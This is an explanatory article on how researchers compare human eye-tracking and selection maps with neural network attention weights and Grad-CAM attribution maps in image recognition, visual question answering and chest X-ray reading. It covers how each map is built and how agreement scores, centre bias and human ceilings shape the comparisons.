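# Human Gaze and Neural Network Attention Maps Compared: Image Recognition, Visual Question Answering and Chest X-ray Reading

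## What a gaze map and a model map each record

When people try to identify what a picture shows, they look at some parts of it and skip others. An image-recognition network, a program that has learned the same task from many labelled pictures, also relies on some parts more than others. A model map is any heat map that represents a network's use of image regions, and researchers have several ways to make one. The human equivalent is usually a gaze map, a heat map built from recorded eye movements. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have compared the two kinds of map to find out whether people and networks rely on the same evidence.

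Checking what a network relies on is useful in practice because the network can be right for reasons nobody would accept. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) trained a network on pictures from an image search to tell doctors from nurses. Its model maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training pictures, test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%.

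In *Creation and validation of a chest X-ray dataset with eye-tracking*, Karargyris, Kashyap and colleagues (2021) recorded one radiologist's eye movements on 1,083 chest X-rays and trained networks to classify the images as normal, pneumonia or congestive heart failure. Their pneumonia example gives a typical pair of maps. The radiologist's gaze settles on a single cloudy patch in the lung, while the model map for the same X-ray does not clearly mark the diseased area. The two maps record different kinds of information, so this mismatch alone does not show that the network used the wrong evidence.

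### The tasks

A chest X-ray classifier gives a score to each finding on a fixed list. MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection from a Boston hospital, has 14 labels, including "No Finding". Software extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports, so each label applies to a whole image and doesn't show where the abnormality is. The network has to learn the relevant region during training, and it may learn to rely on other features instead.

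Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a written question about an image. The question determines which part of the image matters. In an example from *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016), people shown a sports photograph attend to the floor when asked about the type of surface, and to the player and racket when asked which game is being played. Selvaraju and colleagues describe VQA systems of that period as using one network to encode the image and another to encode the question, then merging the two results and picking from about a thousand possible answers. Vision-language models (VLMs), which take in images and text and produce text, can write an answer rather than choose from a fixed set.

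### From eye movements to a gaze map

People see fine detail only with the fovea, a small region of the retina that covers about two degrees of the visual field, roughly a thumb's width at arm's length. According to the review *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?*, the density of cones, the receptors for detailed colour vision, falls more than tenfold within the central few tens of degrees. Sharpness falls with it, and *A geometric method for computing ocular kinematics and classifying gaze events* reports a loss of almost 75% six degrees from the point of gaze and 90% at twenty degrees.

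The eyes therefore have to jump, which they do about three times a second. Each jump, called a saccade, lasts some 20 to 50 milliseconds, during which the brain largely suppresses vision. The eyes take in useful detail during the pauses between jumps, called fixations, which last 200 to 300 milliseconds on average, according to *Eye movements when viewing advertisements*.

Hessels, Niehorster and colleagues (2018) surveyed 124 researchers for *Is the eye-movement field confused about fixations and saccades?* and found that their definitions of a fixation varied widely. One can define a fixation by its purpose (keeping an object on the fovea), by what the eye does (staying still) or by the pattern in the tracker's signal that a program labels as one. Comparisons with networks use the program's label, so the number and length of the fixations depend partly on the program's settings.

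*REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates these steps with recordings from five radiologists. A camera below the screen located the pupil and cornea of one eye 1,000 times a second. Each radiologist first looked at 13 targets so that these positions could be matched to points on the screen. In the main phase, the experimenters accepted this calibration only if the error averaged under 0.6 degrees and never reached 1.5. Software then identified saccades using thresholds for speed (35 degrees per second), acceleration and distance. It excluded blinks and treated the stable periods between saccades as fixations, each with a position, a start and an end. Because the radiologists could zoom and pan, the last step was to convert screen positions into image positions.

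To turn this list into a gaze map, the researchers place a Gaussian on every fixation, a smooth bump that is highest at the centre, and add the bumps up:

$$G(p)=\sum_j d_j\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert p-f_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad \sigma=1^\circ$$

Here $p$ is any point of the image, $f_j$ is the position of fixation $j$ and $d_j$ is its duration. One fixation of 600 milliseconds counts as much as three of 200 in the same place. The spread $\sigma$ of one degree, a little over a centimetre on the radiologists' screen, represents uncertainty about where the eye pointed. The average calibration error in REFLACX was about 0.44 degrees, well within that spread, but errors from cheaper set-ups can exceed it. When Karargyris and colleagues had their radiologist look at a white dot, the recorded gaze missed it by an average of 17 pixels horizontally and 54 vertically. A degree is about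 40 pixels at that screen size and distance, so the vertical error alone was larger than the usual $\sigma$.

Summing fixations into one gaze map discards their order, so the map doesn't show which came first or last. It also combines fixations made while the reader was looking for different things. To get a map for one abnormality, *Localization supervision of chest x-ray classifiers using label-specific eye-tracking annotation* counts only fixations within a time window set by when the radiologist mentions the abnormality in dictation.

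### Maps that people mark by hand

Eye tracking is expensive on a large scale, so some researchers instead ask people to mark or uncover the important regions, which produces a selection map. Das and colleagues showed paid online workers a blurred photograph with a question and had them sharpen parts of it by rubbing with the mouse. In the version the study adopted, the workers already knew the correct answer and had to sharpen just enough for someone else to answer from the result. Such a map records some exploration, because the worker starts from a blur, but it mostly records a judgement about what a person would need to see.

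*Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas* (Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues, 2023) lists several ways in which gaze is a poor guide to the basis of a decision. Faces attract the eyes whether or not they matter to the task. People also look at places where they expected an object but didn't find one. And they can recognise a kitchen or a beach from its general layout in a single glance, so their eye movements show little of the evidence they used. A selection map, in which people mark the areas they rely on, avoids much of this, but it assumes that they know what those areas are.

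### Attention weights

Some networks compute a map in the course of their ordinary work. Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015), in *Show, Attend and Tell*, built one that writes captions. It first converts the image into a grid of $L$ feature vectors $a_1,\dots,a_L$, lists of numbers that each describe one part of the picture. Before writing word $t$, a small scoring network rates every location $i$ in light of the caption so far, which the model summarises in a vector $h_{t-1}$. This gives a score $e_{ti}$. A function called softmax converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the weights fix the proportions of a blend:

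$$e_{ti}=f_{\text{att}}(a_i,h_{t-1}),\qquad \alpha_{ti}=\frac{\exp(e_{ti})}{\sum_{k=1}^{L}\exp(e_{tk})},\qquad z_t=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\alpha_{ti}\,a_i$$

The word-writing part of the model uses the blend $z_t$ to produce each word. The numbers $\alpha_{ti}$ are the attention weights. If a location has a weight of 0.3, its vector makes up 30% of the blend for that word.

Turning these numbers into a single picture requires further choices. For one group of captioning models, *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) takes the 196 weights for each word, averages them across all the words, arranges them in a 14 × 14 grid and enlarges the grid to 256 × 256 pixels. Xu and colleagues added a training penalty that encourages the model to spread its attention evenly over the image in the course of a caption. The better this penalty works, the flatter the average becomes, even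 if the weights for individual words are concentrated on single objects.

Transformers, the network design behind most VLMs, raise another difficulty because they compute many sets of attention weights in parallel, each in a separate "head". The Transformer models in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* have 32 heads, and the study reports the one that best matches human fixations, using cross-validation to keep the images for choosing the head separate from those for scoring it. A good match therefore shows that the model contains a human-like head, but not that the output depended on that head more than on the other 31.

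### Attribution maps and Grad-CAM

Many image classifiers do not compute attention weights. For these, researchers make an attribution map afterwards to show which regions influenced a particular output. One direct method is to cover a patch of the image, run the network again and measure how far the score falls, then repeat this for every patch. Grad-CAM, the most common attribution method, needs only one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass.

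It works on the last convolutional layer. A convolutional network passes small pattern detectors over the whole image, layer after layer, and the last such layer holds a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. Feature map $A^k$ records how strongly learned pattern $k$ is present at each grid position $(i,j)$. Let $y^c$ be the network's score for class $c$, for instance "pneumonia", and let $Z$ be the number of grid positions. Grad-CAM then computes

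$$w_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{(i,j)}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k(i,j)},\qquad L^c(i,j)=\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\sum_k w_k^c\,A^k(i,j)\right)$$

The derivative in the first formula measures how much the class score would rise if pattern $k$ became slightly stronger at one position. Its average over all positions, the weight $w_k^c$, measures how strongly the pattern counts for or against the class. The second formula multiplies each feature map by its weight and adds the results, so a position scores high where patterns that favour the class are strongly present. ReLU replaces every negative total with zero. Selvaraju and colleagues included it to keep only regions that support the class; without it, the maps sometimes also highlighted other objects and located the target less accurately.

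Suppose a pneumonia classifier had two patterns, haze with weight 0.5 and sharp rib edges with weight −0.2. A position with haze at 4 and edges at 1 would score 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. A clear position with haze at 0 and edges at 3 would score −0.6, which ReLU would set to zero.

In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid measures 14 × 14, so each cell covers a block of 16 × 16 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. The published maps look soft because the grid has been enlarged. Gaze maps are soft because of the Gaussians, so the two kinds of map can look similar in texture for reasons unrelated to evidence.

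Grad-CAM also produces a separate map for every possible output. When Selvaraju and colleagues asked a VQA model for the colour of a fire hydrant, the map for "red" covered the hydrant's red lower part, the map for "yellow" covered its cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant. A classifier with 14 labels therefore has 14 maps per X-ray to compare with a radiologist's single gaze map. In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021) had to merge the 14 maps into one before making the comparison.

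Developers of chest X-ray classifiers use Grad-CAM to illustrate what their models respond to. For *FLIFuse*, a pneumonia classifier, the maps show tight hotspots over the affected lung in a bacterial case, a wider spread in a viral one and no concentration on a normal film. These maps are much tidier than those Karargyris and colleagues obtained, but the comparison rests on a handful of example images from each paper. A paper on another classifier, *PulmoX-Net*, warns readers to treat its Grad-CAM maps as coarse localization only.

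### Locations that a model names

A VLM's output can also include the location of the evidence. The model in *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026) reasons in steps, pairing each written thought with the point in the image it refers to, and then gives its answer. Its training data include the fixations of people solving the same problems, but in use it receives only the image and the question. *Seeing through experts' eyes* (Lee, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a chest X-ray model trained on radiologists' gaze that links each finding it reports to a region a clinician can check.

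Named locations are statements about where the evidence lies, so they resemble a selection map more than a gaze map. The image content at a named location may not have determined the answer. This problem of faithfulness also arises for attention weights and attribution maps.

### Two meanings of "saliency map"

The term "saliency map" appears in much of this literature and has two unrelated meanings. In vision science it usually means the output of a fixation predictor, a model built to predict where people look. The Itti-Koch model, an early and influential example, marks places that differ from their surroundings in intensity, colour or orientation. Das and colleagues used a different predictor as a baseline, one trained on the fixations of people who viewed pictures freely for three seconds. Neither model is designed for a specific task such as answering a question or detecting a disease.

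In medical imaging, "saliency map" means an attribution map. *Eye Tracking-Enhanced Deep Learning for Medical Image Analysis* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes saliency maps as showing which input features most influence a model's output, and gives Grad-CAM as an example. A fixation predictor is meant to match human gaze, but an attribution map can describe its network perfectly and look nothing like human gaze. The two are easy to confuse because researchers score both against fixations with the same agreement measures.

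### Human search and whole-image processing

Sharp vision covers only a small area, so people have to search an image, and some of the places they look at turn out to hold nothing. Radiologists do this on purpose. Lee and colleagues describe a standard routine that covers the airways, lungs, heart, diaphragm and any foreign material in order, to avoid missing anything. A bright area on a gaze map may therefore be a place where the reader looked and found nothing wrong. The reader saw the dark areas only in blurred peripheral vision, if at all.

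A standard convolutional network applies the same operations to every part of an image rather than searching it. As Müller and colleagues point out, it processes the dark areas of its map just as much as the bright ones. A dark area on a model map therefore means that the region did not affect the output, not that the network skipped it. Grad-CAM is a partial exception, because its ReLU step also darkens regions that counted against the class. For example, fluid tends to collect in the lower corners of the lungs. If those corners are clear, a radiologist may look at them carefully and rule out fluid. A classifier may lower its score for fluid because of the same clear corners, but its Grad-CAM map for fluid will show nothing there.

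The two maps should therefore differ somewhat even when the person and the network are both right for good reasons. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues expected this before making their comparison, because radiologists inspect many locations, whereas an attribution map should highlight the places where a change would alter the output, which are mainly the abnormalities. The gap should be widest on normal X-rays, where a radiologist still inspects both lungs but the network's map may have no abnormality to highlight.

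A few models are designed not to process the whole image in full detail. *Why We Look Where We Look* (2026) gives a VLM human-like foveated vision, which is sharp at the point of fixation and degraded away from it, and an eye-movement model that chooses where to fixate. Researchers can make this model follow a particular person's sequence of fixations, then compare its description of the scene with the one it gives when the whole image is sharp. Such a model never receives full detail from areas without fixations.

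## How the overlap between two maps is scored

An agreement score is a single number that measures how closely a gaze map and a model map match. Several formulas are in common use, and they often give conflicting results. Wang and Vallejo (2026), in *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, recorded ten people looking at 33 everyday scenes and asked four commercial vision-language models to predict where viewers would look. Gemini Pro ranked first on three scores but last on the fourth, on which GPT-4o ranked first.

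A small example shows why this happens. A person makes ten fixations on a picture divided into a 3 × 3 grid. With semicolons between rows, the gaze map is [0 1 0; 1 4 3; 0 1 0]. The three fixations on the right fall on a lesion. On other pictures people mostly look at the middle, and the average gaze map is [0 1 0; 1 6 1; 0 1 0]. One model outputs this average for every picture. A second model detects lesions, and its map for this picture is [0 0 0; 0 2 8; 0 0 0]. Only the second model's map depends on what the picture shows, but the average map does better on most of the usual scores.

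### Scores that compare whole maps

The Pearson correlation measures whether two maps are high and low in the same places. With $G$ for the gaze map, $M$ for the model map and $\bar G$, $\bar M$ for their mean values,

$$r(G,M)=\frac{\sum_p (G(p)-\bar G)(M(p)-\bar M)}{\sqrt{\sum_p (G(p)-\bar G)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_p (M(p)-\bar M)^2}}$$

Researchers working on medical images often call Pearson correlation normalised cross-correlation, or NCC. It is 1 for maps that differ only in brightness and contrast, and 0 for maps with no linear relation. For the lesion-seeking model, the numerator is 20.9 and the denominator is √16.9 × √56.9, or 31.0, so r = 0.67. The copy of the average gaze scores 0.86. According to *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016), Pearson correlation penalises a map equally for highlighting places nobody looked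 at and for missing places people looked at.

The Spearman rank correlation replaces every value with its rank, then computes the Pearson correlation on the ranks. Das and colleagues used it for their VQA comparison. Because ranks don't record how much brighter one place is than another, a nearly flat map can score well if its tiny differences follow the same order as the other map's values. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, the captioning model that best matched people's gaze by this score spread its attention over the equivalent of 195 of 196 grid cells, while the human gaze maps covered the equivalent of 18 to 26.

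The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence treats both maps as probability distributions. After rescaling each to add up to one, giving $g$ and $m$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,m)=\sum_p g(p)\,\log_2\frac{g(p)}{m(p)}$$

KL divergence is zero for identical maps, and higher values are worse. The gaze map weights each term, so the severe penalties are for places where people looked but the model map is close to zero. The lesion-seeking model's map is exactly zero in three fixated cells, so its divergence is infinite. Software prevents this by adding a tiny constant, whose size affects the result. Bylinskii and colleagues took perfect maps and set a random quarter of the above-average pixels to zero. Pearson correlation fell only from 1.00 to 0.85, but KL divergence became worse than for a uniform map. Gemini Pro came last on KL divergence, so a map with well-placed peaks and nearly empty surroundings could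 explain its mixed results.

### Scores taken at the fixations

Other scores use the positions of the fixations, $x_1,\dots,x_N$, without first blurring them into a map. Normalized scanpath saliency (NSS) is the average height of the model map at those positions, measured in standard deviations above the map's own mean:

$$\mathrm{NSS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{M(x_i)-\bar M}{\sigma_M}$$

Here $\sigma_M$ is the standard deviation of the model map. An NSS of zero is chance level, and NSS has no fixed maximum. On the grid, where nothing is blurred, NSS equals the Pearson correlation times 1.23 for every model, so the two measures rank models in the same order.

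AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, has a simpler reading than its name suggests. It is the probability that the model map is higher at a random fixation $x^+$ than at a random comparison point $x^-$, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUC}=P\big(M(x^+)>M(x^-)\big)+\tfrac12\,P\big(M(x^+)=M(x^-)\big)$$

A map that performs at chance has an AUC of 0.5. AUC depends only on how the map's values are ranked, and Bylinskii and colleagues found that low values in places nobody looked at reduce the score very little. A map usually can't score 1. Wilming, Betz and colleagues (2011) point out in *Measures and Limits of Models of Fixation Selection* that people could eventually fixate any point if the recording ran long enough, so fixations and comparison points overlap. On the grid, even an exact copy of the person's gaze has an AUC of only 0.81.

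Log-likelihood gain, also called information gain, treats the model map as a forecast of where a fixation will land and compares it with a baseline forecast $b$:

$$\mathrm{IG}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\log_2 m(x_i)-\log_2 b(x_i)\big]$$

The gain is measured in bits per fixation. *Disentangling top-down vs. bottom-up and low-level vs. high-level influences on eye movements* (2018) explains that a gain of one bit means the model's density is on average twice the baseline's at the fixated places, roughly like halving the area where a fixation might fall. More generally, a gain of $x$ bits means an average factor of $2^x$. In *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?*, Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2014) note that always naming the correct quarter of the image would gain two bits over a uniform forecast. The gain is essentially the baseline's KL divergence minus the model's,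 so zeros in the model map are as damaging here as they are for KL divergence.

### Centre bias

People tend to look at the middle of an image, whatever it shows. Photographers usually put their subject there, and people viewing pictures on a laboratory screen favour the middle even when the subject is elsewhere. If a score isn't corrected for this centre bias, a model can score higher just by highlighting the middle of the image.

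A map can score well just by favouring the centre of the picture. Bylinskii and colleagues tested this on 300 photographs that 39 people had each viewed for two seconds. A central blob, the same for every picture, reached an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.80 for one viewer's gaze map used to predict where the others looked. On a different set of 463 photographs, Kümmerer and colleagues found that the average viewing pattern alone gained 0.89 bits over a uniform forecast. That was 42% of the 2.1 bits that could be gained by knowing where other people looked in the same picture. *Learning a Saliency Evaluation Metric Using Crowdsourced Perceptual Judgments* (2018) reports that some fixation predictors improve their AUC markedly just by favouring the centre or cutting off the borders.

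This bias is even stronger in chest X-rays because they all have nearly the same layout. When Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues used plain NCC, an outline of the lung region matched radiologists' gaze about as well as another radiologist's gaze did. To measure the bias, they aligned the gaze maps using boxes around the lungs and heart, averaged them, and fitted the average back to each X-ray. Their correction therefore accounts for the position of the lungs in each image as well as a general preference for the middle.

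### Shuffled scores and other corrections

Shuffled NCC subtracts the model map's correlation with the average gaze map, $B$:

$$\mathrm{sNCC}=\mathrm{NCC}(G,M)-\mathrm{NCC}(B,M)$$

The copy of the average gaze correlates perfectly with $B$, so it scores 0.86 − 1 = −0.14. The lesion-seeking model has a correlation of only 0.22 with $B$, so it scores 0.67 − 0.22 = 0.45 and now ranks above the copy.

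Shuffled AUC uses the ordinary AUC formula but draws the comparison points from the average gaze map, or from fixations on other images, instead of evenly from the whole picture. Many comparison points then fall in the middle of the picture, as many fixations do. Over a large set of images, a map that shows only the average gaze pattern scores about 0.5.

Partial correlation is another option. It removes from both maps whatever the average gaze can account for, then correlates what remains:

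$$r_{GM\cdot B}=\frac{r_{GM}-r_{GB}\,r_{MB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{GB}^2)(1-r_{MB}^2)}}$$

Log-likelihood gain can use the average gaze as its baseline $b$, so it needs no new formula. *DeepGaze IIE* (2021), a paper on a fixation predictor, uses this baseline.

The table gives all these scores for the example grid, with a third map that copies the person's gaze exactly.

| Score | Copy of the average gaze | Lesion-seeking model | Exact copy of the person's gaze |
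|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation (NCC) | 0.86 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.97 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| NSS | 1.05 | 0.83 | 1.23 |
| AUC | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| KL divergence in bits (lower is better) | 0.24 | infinite | 0 |
| Shuffled NCC | −0.14 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Shuffled AUC | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Partial correlation (Pearson) | undefined | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Gain over average gaze, bits per fixation | 0 | minus infinity | 0.24 |

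Both shuffled scores rank the lesion-seeking model above an exact copy of the gaze, because they reward departures from the average pattern and the person's own map contains much of that pattern. *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge, 2017) shows that the best map for shuffled AUC is the true fixation density divided by the average density, which exaggerates whatever was unusual about the viewing. A map with a high shuffled score therefore identifies places that drew more gaze than usual, but it may still look quite unlike the gaze map. This affects how to interpret the chest X-ray comparison, in which one model equalled the radiologists on shuffled NCC but not on shuffled AUC. Bylinskii and colleagues also object that if the important object really is in the middle, a correct map can score no better than chance on shuffled AUC.

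Partial correlation and log-likelihood gain both rank the exact copy first. The gain gives the lesion-seeking model a low score, though, and that score depends on how the zeros are filled. It is −0.66 bits if the average gaze makes up a tenth of the model's forecast and +0.12 bits if the average gaze makes up half. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* handles this by fitting a blur width and a uniform background separately for each model on 336 trials, then scoring the models on 362 others. Its baseline is also uniform, so naming points near the middle still raises a model's score if people tend to look there.

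Correcting for centre bias can change a score considerably. In one task in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, participants described each picture. The average gaze map from the other pictures reached 94% of the human ceiling, more than any of the four models trained for the study. The best of those models reached 89%, which fell to 54% when partial correlation was used to correct for centre bias. The same correction lowered the score of GBVS, a fixation predictor, from 92% to 21%.

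### Human ceilings

People fixate different places in the same picture, so no single map can match all of them. Researchers therefore measure how well people agree and use this human ceiling as the level a model could be expected to reach. The ceiling depends heavily on how they calculate it.

*Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* compares every participant with every other and uses the average as the ceiling for model scores. For the description task, the ceiling is a Spearman correlation of 0.248. The best trained model averaged 0.222 against individual participants, or 89% of the ceiling.

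A ceiling like this is easier to approach than it sounds. If each person's gaze map combines a pattern everyone shares with a part unique to that person, the unique parts of both maps lower the correlation between two people, but only one unique part lowers the correlation between a person and a model that shows just the shared pattern. If the shared pattern accounts for a fraction ρ of the variation in each map, two people's maps correlate at ρ, while the shared pattern correlates with each person's map at √ρ. With ρ = 0.25, the ceiling is 0.25 and the best possible map scores 0.50. On this simplified account, the model that reached 89% of the ceiling achieved only about 45% of what was possible.

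Averaging the maps of several people cancels some of what is specific to each person, which raises the ceiling. The next table shows the ceiling calculated in three ways under the same assumptions, still with ρ = 0.25. Each model is scored against the same kind of human map that the ceiling uses as its target.

| How the ceiling is calculated | Ceiling | Model that matches the shared pattern as well as one person does | Model that shows exactly the shared pattern |
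|---|---|---|---|
| One person against one other | 0.25 | 0.25 (100% of ceiling) | 0.50 (200%) |
| One person against the mean of four others | 0.38 | 0.38 (100%) | 0.76 (200%) |
| Mean of 11 people against the mean of 11 others | 0.79 | 0.44 (56%) | 0.89 (113%) |

So the same model can score 100% or 56% of the human ceiling, depending on the method. On the first two methods, "as good as a human" means as good as one person at predicting other people, and a model at that level can still improve a lot. Bylinskii and colleagues found a similar gap in real data. One viewer's map predicted the gaze of the other 38 viewers with a Pearson correlation of 0.53. To estimate the limit, they used maps from groups of up to 19 viewers to predict the gaze of other groups of the same size, then extrapolated to infinitely many viewers, which gave a correlation of 1.00.

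Comparisons with networks use all these methods. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues compare one radiologist with the mean of the other four, and score their models against the same four-person means. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* switches to split halves for its five additional scores, comparing the mean map of a random half of the participants with that of the other half. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* describes a human reference that splits a single viewing and scores a summary of the odd-numbered fixations against the even-numbered ones. This measures how consistent one person is during a trial rather than whether people agree.

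Centre bias also raises a ceiling, because people agree more when they all favour the middle of the image. Controlling for this bias with partial correlation lowers the ceiling for the description task from 0.248 to 0.203. Wilming and colleagues found that a ceiling limits only predictions of the average viewer, and that predictions using a particular person's viewing habits can exceed it.

### Blur and map resolution

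Small errors in position lower the score more on a fine grid than on a coarse one. If all the gaze on a strip of four cells falls in the first cell, [10 0 0 0], and the model highlights only the second, [0 10 0 0], the Pearson correlation is −0.33. Merging the cells in pairs turns both maps into [10 0], which raises the correlation to 1. Blurring has a similar effect because it spreads each peak into the surrounding area, turning near misses into partial matches.

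No single map can do best on every score, even when the true fixation density is known, because the best amount of blur depends on the score. Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge show that the best map for Pearson correlation is very nearly the true density blurred with the same Gaussian used to make the gaze map. A model map can therefore score lower on correlation because it is too sharp, even if its peaks are in the right places. For NSS, the best map is the unblurred density.

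*Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* scored its model maps at different amounts of blur. With the best blur for each model, the four trained models' scores, as percentages of the human ceiling, rose by 3.5 to 14.4 percentage points, and their ranking stayed the same. Wang and Vallejo blurred the human maps with a 30-pixel Gaussian and the model maps with a 60-pixel one. They chose the wider blur because each vision-language model named only 20 to 25 points, but some of the measured agreement depends on that choice.

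Enlarging a coarse map adds no detail. The captioning models' enlarged maps each have 65,536 pixels, all derived from just 196 grid cells. A correlation over that many pixels can look far more certain than it is, so the number of images and viewers is a better guide to the amount of evidence.

### Why scores from different studies do not share a scale

Scores with the same name can measure different things. Bylinskii and colleagues calculate AUC from recorded fixations, while Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues use 1,000 points drawn at random from the gaze map. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* treats the brightest 5% of pixels in the average gaze map as fixations, and Wang and Vallejo do the same with every pixel above a tenth of the map's maximum. Bits per fixation depend on the baseline, because a gain over a uniform map includes centre bias and a gain over the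 average gaze does not.

Scores also depend on the images and viewers. Wilming and colleagues warn that some sets of fixations are harder to predict than others, which confounds comparisons between studies. Gaze is easier to predict when one face dominates a picture than when viewers spread their fixations over a crowded street. A map averaged over many viewers is also easier to match than one person's map.

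GPT-4o's AUC of 0.81 in Wang and Vallejo's study is hard to interpret. It can't be soundly compared with the 0.80 that Bylinskii and colleagues found for a single human viewer, or with their 0.78 for a central blob, because the pictures, viewing times and definitions of a fixation all differ. Wang and Vallejo report no central-blob score or human ceiling for their own pictures, and for NSS they cite a typical human range of 1 to 3 from earlier work. Their prompt also asked the models to apply a mild centre bias, and they did not use a shuffled score, which would show how much this helped.

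Comparisons within a study are safer if the study treats all the maps alike and reports both a centre-bias baseline and a human ceiling. Rankings can still depend on the score. When Bylinskii and colleagues ranked fixation predictors, Pearson correlation, NSS and AUC gave similar rankings, while KL divergence and shuffled AUC gave different ones. *Saliency Prediction in the Deep Learning Era* (2018) notes that, of two leading benchmarks at the time, one ranked models by ordinary AUC and the other by shuffled AUC.

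A score expressed as a percentage of the human ceiling depends on the baseline it is measured from. In the 2014 study by Kümmerer and colleagues, the best fixation predictor gained 1.29 of the 2.1 bits available over a uniform map, or 62%. The same predictor scored 34% when the baseline was the average viewing pattern.

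## The first large comparison in visual question answering, 2016

In June 2016, Das and colleagues at Virginia Tech and Facebook AI Research released VQA-HAT (for "Human ATtention"), the first large set of human maps for VQA. It holds selection maps for about 60,000 picture-question pairs. The team compared some of these with the attention weights of two leading VQA models and concluded that the models "do not seem to be looking at the same regions as humans". The output of a fixation predictor that did not receive the question matched the human maps better than the models' maps did.

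### Three interfaces

The researchers tried three interfaces for sharpening blurred pictures by rubbing them. In all three, the blur left the general layout visible, so workers could choose where to rub, and rubbing the same place again made it sharper.

In the first interface, workers saw only the question and had to type the answer. They often rubbed lightly over large areas in search of it, and they didn't know when to stop. Asked how many players were visible, a worker might uncover two, answer "2" and never reach the third. Mistakes like this particularly affected counting and "Is there ...?" questions.

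The second interface showed the correct answer. Workers had to sharpen as little of the image as possible while still letting someone else answer the question. A worker who knew there were three players kept sharpening until all three were visible. The third interface also showed the sharp original. In principle this gave workers the most information, but they had to imagine a person who couldn't see it, and the task proved counterintuitive.

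To choose between the interfaces, the researchers gave the partly sharpened pictures to a second group of people and asked them the same questions.

| What the second group saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Picture sharpened without knowing the answer | 75.2% |
| Picture sharpened knowing the answer | 78.7% |
| Picture sharpened knowing the answer and seeing the original | 71.2% |
| Original picture | 80.0% |

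People score well below 100% even with the original image, because the benchmark compares each answer with those of ten earlier respondents. An answer earns full marks if at least three of them gave it, according to *Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Visual Grounding from Attention Supervision Mining* (Zhang, Niebles and Soto, 2018).

Das and colleagues adopted the second interface, where people scored within 1.3 percentage points of those who saw the original picture. Its maps therefore usually reveal enough to answer the question. But some questions are easy to guess from the layout or the wording, and the researchers report no score for people who saw only the blurred picture, so it is unclear how much the sharpened regions contributed.

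About 800 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then produced the dataset. It covers 58,475 of the benchmark's 248,349 training pairs and 1,374 of its 121,512 validation pairs. Three workers marked each validation pair so the researchers could measure how well people agreed.

### The headline result

One of the two models, the Stacked Attention Network (SAN), computes attention weights over the picture twice, the second time to narrow down the first selection. The other, the Hierarchical Co-Attention Network (HieCoAtt), led the public VQA Challenge at the time and produces separate maps from the single words, the phrases and the whole question. Neither model was trained on human maps. Both learned their attention weights only through training to answer correctly, and Das and colleagues called it "simply fortuitous" that some of the resulting maps make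 sense to people.

The researchers reduced every map to a 14 × 14 grid and computed the Spearman rank correlation. They preferred ranks because a single model setting can concentrate or spread out the attention weights without changing their order. The table gives the averages over the validation pairs and the results for a smaller set described below.

| Map compared with a person's map | All validation pairs | Without centre-biased human maps |
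|---|---|---|
| SAN | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| HieCoAtt, single words | 0.246 | 0.062 |
| HieCoAtt, phrases | 0.256 | 0.048 |
| HieCoAtt, whole question | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Fixation predictor | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Fixed central blob | 0.458 | not reported |
| Another person's map | 0.623 | not reported |

The VQA models did better than random maps, which scored zero, but far worse than another person, who scored 0.623. A model can exceed the human score. Qiao, Dong and Xu (2017), in *Exploring Human-like Attention Supervision in Visual Question Answering*, trained a network on the VQA-HAT training maps to predict where workers would sharpen, and it scored 0.668. The picture and the question therefore contain enough information to predict people's maps fairly well, and random marking by workers can't explain the VQA models' low scores. Part of the 0.668 may come from the workers' preference for the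 middle of the picture, which the network could also learn.

### What the centre of the picture explains

A map with the same central blob for every picture correlated at 0.458 with people's maps, so it also beat both VQA models. Its correlation with the fixation predictor's maps was 0.877. Most of the predictor's success therefore came from favouring the centre. Das and colleagues suggest that favouring the centre worked partly because the people who wrote the questions were looking at the pictures and probably tended to ask about prominent objects there.

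Adjusting for the blob with the partial correlation formula lowers the fixation predictor's score from 0.50 to about 0.22, but agreement between people only from 0.62 to about 0.52. These are rough estimates because they use averages, and an exact calculation would need the values for each picture. The study doesn't report how the VQA models' maps correlate with the blob, so their scores can't be adjusted in the same way.

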